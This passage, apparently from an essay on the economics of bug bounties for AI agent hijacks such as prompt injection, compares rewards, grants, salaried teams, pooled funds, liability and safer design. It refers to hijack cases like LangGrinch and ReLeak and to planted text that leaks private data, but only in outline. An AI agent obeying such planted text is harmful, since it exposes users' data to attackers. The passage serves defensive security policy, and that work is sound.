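The $4,000 reward fails in every row, and the $7,500 reward passes only when an AI-assisted search costs $500. Both results are fairly robust. Google's $20,000 reward could pass or fail, depending mostly on how much AI-assisted searching now costs. Whether the $100,000 reward passes depends almost entirely on how rare qualifying flaws are.

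Even a $4,000 reward would justify an AI-assisted search if the search cost less than $336. This is plausible, because one model found a serious WordPress flaw for about $25. But published figures like this usually cover only a successful run, and a researcher also pays for failed runs and spends time checking the model's output.

The 60% duplicate rate is a guess, though there are signs of high overlap. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, reports that in May Linux creator Linus Torvalds called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable". Different researchers were using the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws. Monthly reports and enquiries to the security inbox of OpenSSL, the encryption library, rose from around nine to roughly 70.

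Cyata found LangGrinch even though the $4,000 reward would not have covered a long search, but it could also use the finding for advertising. People may therefore still look for flaws when the reward is below break-even, but something else has to fund the search, and the company offering the bounty has little influence over where they look.

### What would replace the guesses

Companies already know some of the missing numbers: how many valid hijack reports they receive, how many are duplicates, and what they pay for each type of flaw. Publishing these numbers once a year would determine $d$ and $q$ without revealing any unfixed flaw.

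The cost of failed searches is harder to measure because people don't report them. AI tools may help, since they can log the cost of every run, including those that find nothing. To estimate $p$, a company could plant known flaws in a test copy of its agent and record how many hired researchers find them in 200 hours. The planted flaws would need to resemble real ones, which is difficult for a new type of hijack.

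How much harm a bounty report prevents depends on whether attackers would have found the flaw. When Microsoft receives a report about Copilot, it can search its logs for signs that someone has already used the flaw. The share of reported flaws that attackers had already used would be a much better guide than the rediscovery rates from 2017, which mix attackers with honest researchers. Framework maintainers usually can't check for earlier attacks, because the logs belong to the companies that run the software.

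### The same rewards against rival offers and harm

None of the four rewards reaches the $412,000 needed to match the hypothetical broker. But that figure assumes a $1 million offer, and no broker is known to have offered that much for an agent hijack. If the exploit depended on planted text with a 50% chance of failing each month, the same offer would be worth about $60,000 to the seller, which is less than OpenAI's $100,000 reward but more than Google's $20,000. Without real offers for agent hijacks, nobody can say whether the rewards are competitive.

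Comparing payments with the harm prevented gives clearer answers, but they differ by type of flaw. In the earlier framework example, fixing a flaw saved users an average of $100,000. The average payment needed per new flaw is about $71,400 for a skilled search and $16,700 for an AI-assisted one. Both are worth buying, so a payment of $4,000 is too low. However, the skilled search would no longer be worth buying if the harm were 30% smaller.

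Whether a reward is large enough for a product like Copilot depends on how many other flaws would serve the attacker equally well. At the 5.7% rediscovery rate, fixing the only flaw that allowed a $10 million theft would save $570,000 on average, and a $7,500 reward would be about 1% of that. With 100 equivalent flaws, fixing one would save only $1,700, less than a quarter of the reward. A low reward can therefore be sensible for yet another text that succeeds against a model, but it is too low for a rare product flaw.

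### Paying for results or paying for time

A company that wants more searching can raise its top reward. In March 2025, OpenAI raised its maximum for exceptional flaws from $20,000 to $100,000 (*Security on the Path to AGI*, 2025). A higher maximum costs nothing until someone earns it, but it mainly attracts people who expect to find an exceptional flaw. GitHub also pays well for lesser flaws. Its invitation-only program offers $7,500 for a flaw of medium severity, as much as OpenAI's safety program offered for the worst hijacks when it opened.

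Grants pay the researcher in advance. Suppose a company gives $5,000 towards each $15,000 skilled search. The researcher's cost falls to $10,000, and the break-even reward falls from $102,000 to about $68,000. But the company funds almost five searches for every new flaw, so it spends about $23,800 on grants and $47,600 on rewards per flaw. The total is $71,400, the same as without grants.

A grant shifts some of the risk to the company. A researcher in the earlier example had a 31% chance of earning nothing in half a year, a risk that a large company can bear much more easily than a person with rent to pay. But a grant also pays people who don't search very hard, so it suits researchers whose work the company already knows.

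In the two years to March 2025, OpenAI's grant program reviewed over 1,000 applications and funded 28 projects, including some on prompt injection. OpenAI also introduced microgrants in the form of credits for using its models. These credits probably cost OpenAI less than they are worth to researchers, and they cover an expense that a researcher might not otherwise recover. But the experiments they fund may not involve searching OpenAI's own products for flaws.

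Invited events fall between grants and bounties. Google's cost about $12,300 per report for cloud products and $5,700 for AI products, but those averages include minor flaws and leave out staff time. With a fixed prize pool, inviting more people adds variety but reduces what each can expect to win, so some will try less hard. *Decentralized Attack Search and the Design of Bug Bounty Schemes* therefore models both the size of the crowd and whether to add paid experts as the organiser's choices.

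### Bounties compared with salaries

A company could also hire people to search for flaws. Walshe and Simpson, in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, compared hiring with running a bounty program, using data on 212 HackerOne programs from December 2018 and January 2019. They divided what each program had paid by the number of days since its launch and found an average of $230 a day, or $83,950 a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about $46,000 to $122,000.

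Hiring another software engineer would cost an estimated $65,133 in the first year, based on the average London salary plus recruitment. A program cost more than one engineer but less than two. The average program could expect 156 valid reports a year, 13 of them critical. That works out at $538 per valid report, which seems like very good value.

The estimate of 13 critical flaws is doubtful. Walshe and Simpson took the proportions of each severity from 3,000 recently disclosed reports, in which a critical flaw earned an average of $7,924. Thirteen such flaws would cost about $103,000, more than the average program spends in a year. Paying the average reward for each of 156 reports with the same mix of severities would cost about $236,000. The disclosed reports were probably more serious than usual, or came from programs that pay more.

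The comparison also leaves out the staff who check reports and fix flaws. Walshe and Simpson acknowledge that it is of limited use without a measure of how many flaws an engineer would find or prevent. An average London software engineer in 2019 is also a poor proxy for someone who can break an AI agent. Walshe and Simpson conclude that bounties are a valuable complement to a company's other ways of finding flaws, which is easier to defend than any claim that bounties are cheaper.

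Bounties look cheap partly because researchers bear the cost of failure. If skilled searches cost $15,000 and succeed 30% of the time, a salaried team would spend $50,000 per flaw, compared with $71,400 through bounties. The team saves money because its members can search different parts of the product instead of finding the same flaws. But many outside researchers work for much less than $75 an hour, and they may look where the team wouldn't.

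### Searching with the company's own AI

Coordination saves more on AI-assisted searches, because more of their finds are duplicates. In the invented case, a company that ran the $2,000 search itself would spend about $6,700 per flaw instead of $16,700 through bounties. A company should therefore run the available models on its own agent before it asks outsiders to look. Attackers can run similar models, so the flaws these models find are the ones attackers are most likely to find first.

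OpenAI is combining this approach with outside expertise in its sprint with Cathedral. The two groups could find flaws that either would miss alone. OpenAI's announcement gives no costs or results, so it isn't yet clear whether the sprint works better than higher bounties.

AI companies can also make it easier for defenders at other organizations to search for flaws. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes a scheme that gives vetted defenders more capable models with fewer restrictions, and requires stronger vetting as the models become more powerful. OpenAI has a commercial interest in more people using its models for security, but the scheme could help a framework maintainer who has no money for bounties.

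Cheap scanning is less useful to an organisation that can't repair what it finds. Quincy Castro of the security company Chainguard told Poireault that banks had used leading models to find flaws "they are not equipped to fix."

### Making the beneficiaries pay

Companies that depend on a free framework could jointly fund the search for its flaws. *The Case for a Bug Bounty Program of Last Resort* (Frei and Rochford, 2021) estimates the cost of a very large program of this kind, in which a central fund would pay $50,000 for a medium-severity flaw, $150,000 for a high-severity one and $250,000 for a critical one. The 500 suppliers with the most flaws accounted for 81% of all flaws published in 2020, and buying those suppliers' flaws at these prices would have cost $1.73 billion.

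They compare this with cybercrime losses of $1 trillion a year. The fund would pay for itself if it reduced those losses by about 0.17%, although they use a more cautious 0.5%. They acknowledge that estimates of the losses range from $100 billion to $6 trillion, so the required reduction could be anywhere from 1.7% down to 0.03%.

A bigger problem is that people found and published the 2020 flaws without this fund, so its value depends on how many more they would find because of it. If the fund increased the number of flaws found by 20% and paid for all of them, it would spend about $2.1 billion, or roughly $700,000 for each extra flaw. A fund for agent frameworks should therefore concentrate on software that few people are searching for flaws.

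Frei and Rochford are more persuasive about who can't pay. At their prices, Microsoft's flaws would have cost 0.11% of its revenue, but those of GitLab, the code-hosting platform, would have cost 17.5%, and the Linux distribution Debian had no revenue.

Node.js, which lost its rewards when the Internet Bug Bounty paused, now has a much smaller fund. In September 2026 the OpenJS Foundation, which supports Node.js and other JavaScript projects, started a program whose partners must contribute at least $100,000 a year. Half the money goes to bounties and half to maintainers who fix flaws and prepare releases. The first two partners are the security companies Socket and Aikido. Partners get publicity on the project's security pages, which gives them a reason to pay instead of waiting for others to.

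Two contributions of the minimum amount would put $100,000 a year into bounties. At the hypothetical costs, that would pay for finding one or two flaws through skilled searches, or about six through AI-assisted ones.

The same costs determine how many users would need to join a fund for an agent framework. If each fix saves all users a combined $100,000, a fund that pays $71,400 per flaw breaks even for its members only if they receive at least 71% of the savings. At $16,700 per flaw, the required share falls to 17%. A few large companies might account for that much, so cheaper searching makes pooled funding much easier to arrange.

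Liability would make companies pay when a flaw harms their customers. In the earlier Copilot example, if Microsoft had to compensate customers, the $412,000 reward would be cheaper overall than the $100,000 one. In the economic model in *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, penalties for breaches and subsidies for bounties reinforce each other, so a government might get more from using both than from using either alone.

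Liability suits companies that sell agents much better than volunteers who give away a connector. A volunteer facing a $10 million claim would probably withdraw the software. Making the seller of the finished agent liable avoids this, and gives the seller a reason to fund searches for flaws in the frameworks it uses. But a company might not invite reports if it feared that a court would treat every reported flaw it hadn't fixed as evidence of negligence.

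### The case that rewards are too low

The low rewards for framework flaws and rare product flaws are hard to justify. The largest rewards promised for hijacks are often less than a skilled search costs, while the harm prevented, most of it to outsiders, can be much greater than that cost.

Raising these rewards would also be cheap compared with a serious leak. If OpenAI's safety program received 20 valid hijack reports a year and raised the reward for each from $7,500 to $30,000, those reports would cost another $450,000 a year. Each additional report would cost $30,000, but preventing one $10 million leak would save enough to cover the $450,000 increase for roughly two decades.

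The company can offer a higher reward without knowing how many flaws exist. If its agent is as secure as it believes, few people will claim the reward. If 50 people claim it in a month, the company pays $1.5 million and learns that the agent has a serious design problem. The company needs to limit payments for variations of one technique and have enough staff to reject false reports, or it will pay for much less information than it expected.

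Based on Google's results, raising rewards for specific, valuable targets seems better than raising them for all agent hijacks, because most of the money from a general increase could go to flaws that researchers would have reported anyway.

### The case for safer design and faster repair

More reports are of little use to a team that can't act on them. The earlier formula for the race between researchers and attackers shows how much repair time matters. In the starting case, each side finds the flaw at an average rate of three times a year, and fixing it takes three months.

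| Change | Chance that the fix comes first |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Researchers find flaws twice as fast | 31% |
| Repairs take one month instead of three | 39% |
| Both | 52% |

Doubling the researchers' rate could also be expensive. The logarithmic elasticities from Google imply that rewards would have to rise to about 1.8 times their present level if researchers responded as they did for high-merit flaws, and to about 6.5 times if they responded as they did for high-severity ones.

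*How to Make My Bug Bounty Cost-Effective* (Zhang, Demirezen and Kumar, 2024) reaches a related result with a game-theoretical model in which a company sets its bounty while allowing for how researchers will respond. A bounty helps the company discover flaws but adds risk after discovery, for example if details leak before the company has a fix. In the model, patching complexity and the bounty are substitutes, so a company whose flaws are harder to patch should offer less, because each report brings less benefit and a longer period of danger.

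The model also implies that having more researchers, or more capable ones, does not necessarily lower the total cost. Stronger legal protection for researchers does not necessarily raise it either, contrary to what many businesses believe. These results are theoretical, so they show what can happen but not how often it does.

Bounties can displace better security work. In *An economic analysis of third-party software reliability improvement*, Zhou, Ma and Feng (2023) model a platform and a vendor that sells software on it, and find conditions in which a bounty program makes the software less reliable overall. The decisions in their model depend partly on how efficiently the vendor itself can invest in reliability. An agent company could make a similar mistake by relying on outside reports instead of checking permissions before release.

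Safer design has its biggest advantage when many flaws lead to the same theft. The next table uses the $10 million loss and the 5.7% rediscovery rate, and assumes a company pays $71,400 for each flaw.

| Equivalent flaws | Cost of buying half | Harm prevented by fixing half | Harm prevented by a design that removes all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $357,000 | $1.9 million | $4.4 million |
| 100 | $3.6 million | $504,000 | Almost $10 million |

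If there are ten flaws, bounties are a good investment even if they find only half of them. If there are 100, the company spends seven times as much on bounties as it saves, and it would do better to pay for a general block on outgoing private data, even if that cost several million dollars.

Much of the new money is already going to repair. Poireault counts at least five industry projects for securing open-source software announced between May and July 2026. The US government added Gold Eagle, a program meant to receive flaw reports and coordinate patches. *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs* (Moon, 2026) describes a similar effort called Patch the Planet. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) covers OpenAI's five-stage plan for handling flaws that AI finds, which is based on its work with the programming language PHP. Under the plan,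 maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

LangGrinch went unnoticed for years but took only 20 days to fix, so faster repair would not have helped. With ReLeak, Cato had already found the flaws, but Microsoft was slow to fix them. A larger bounty would have done little to shorten that delay, but one more engineer working on Copilot might have shortened it a lot.
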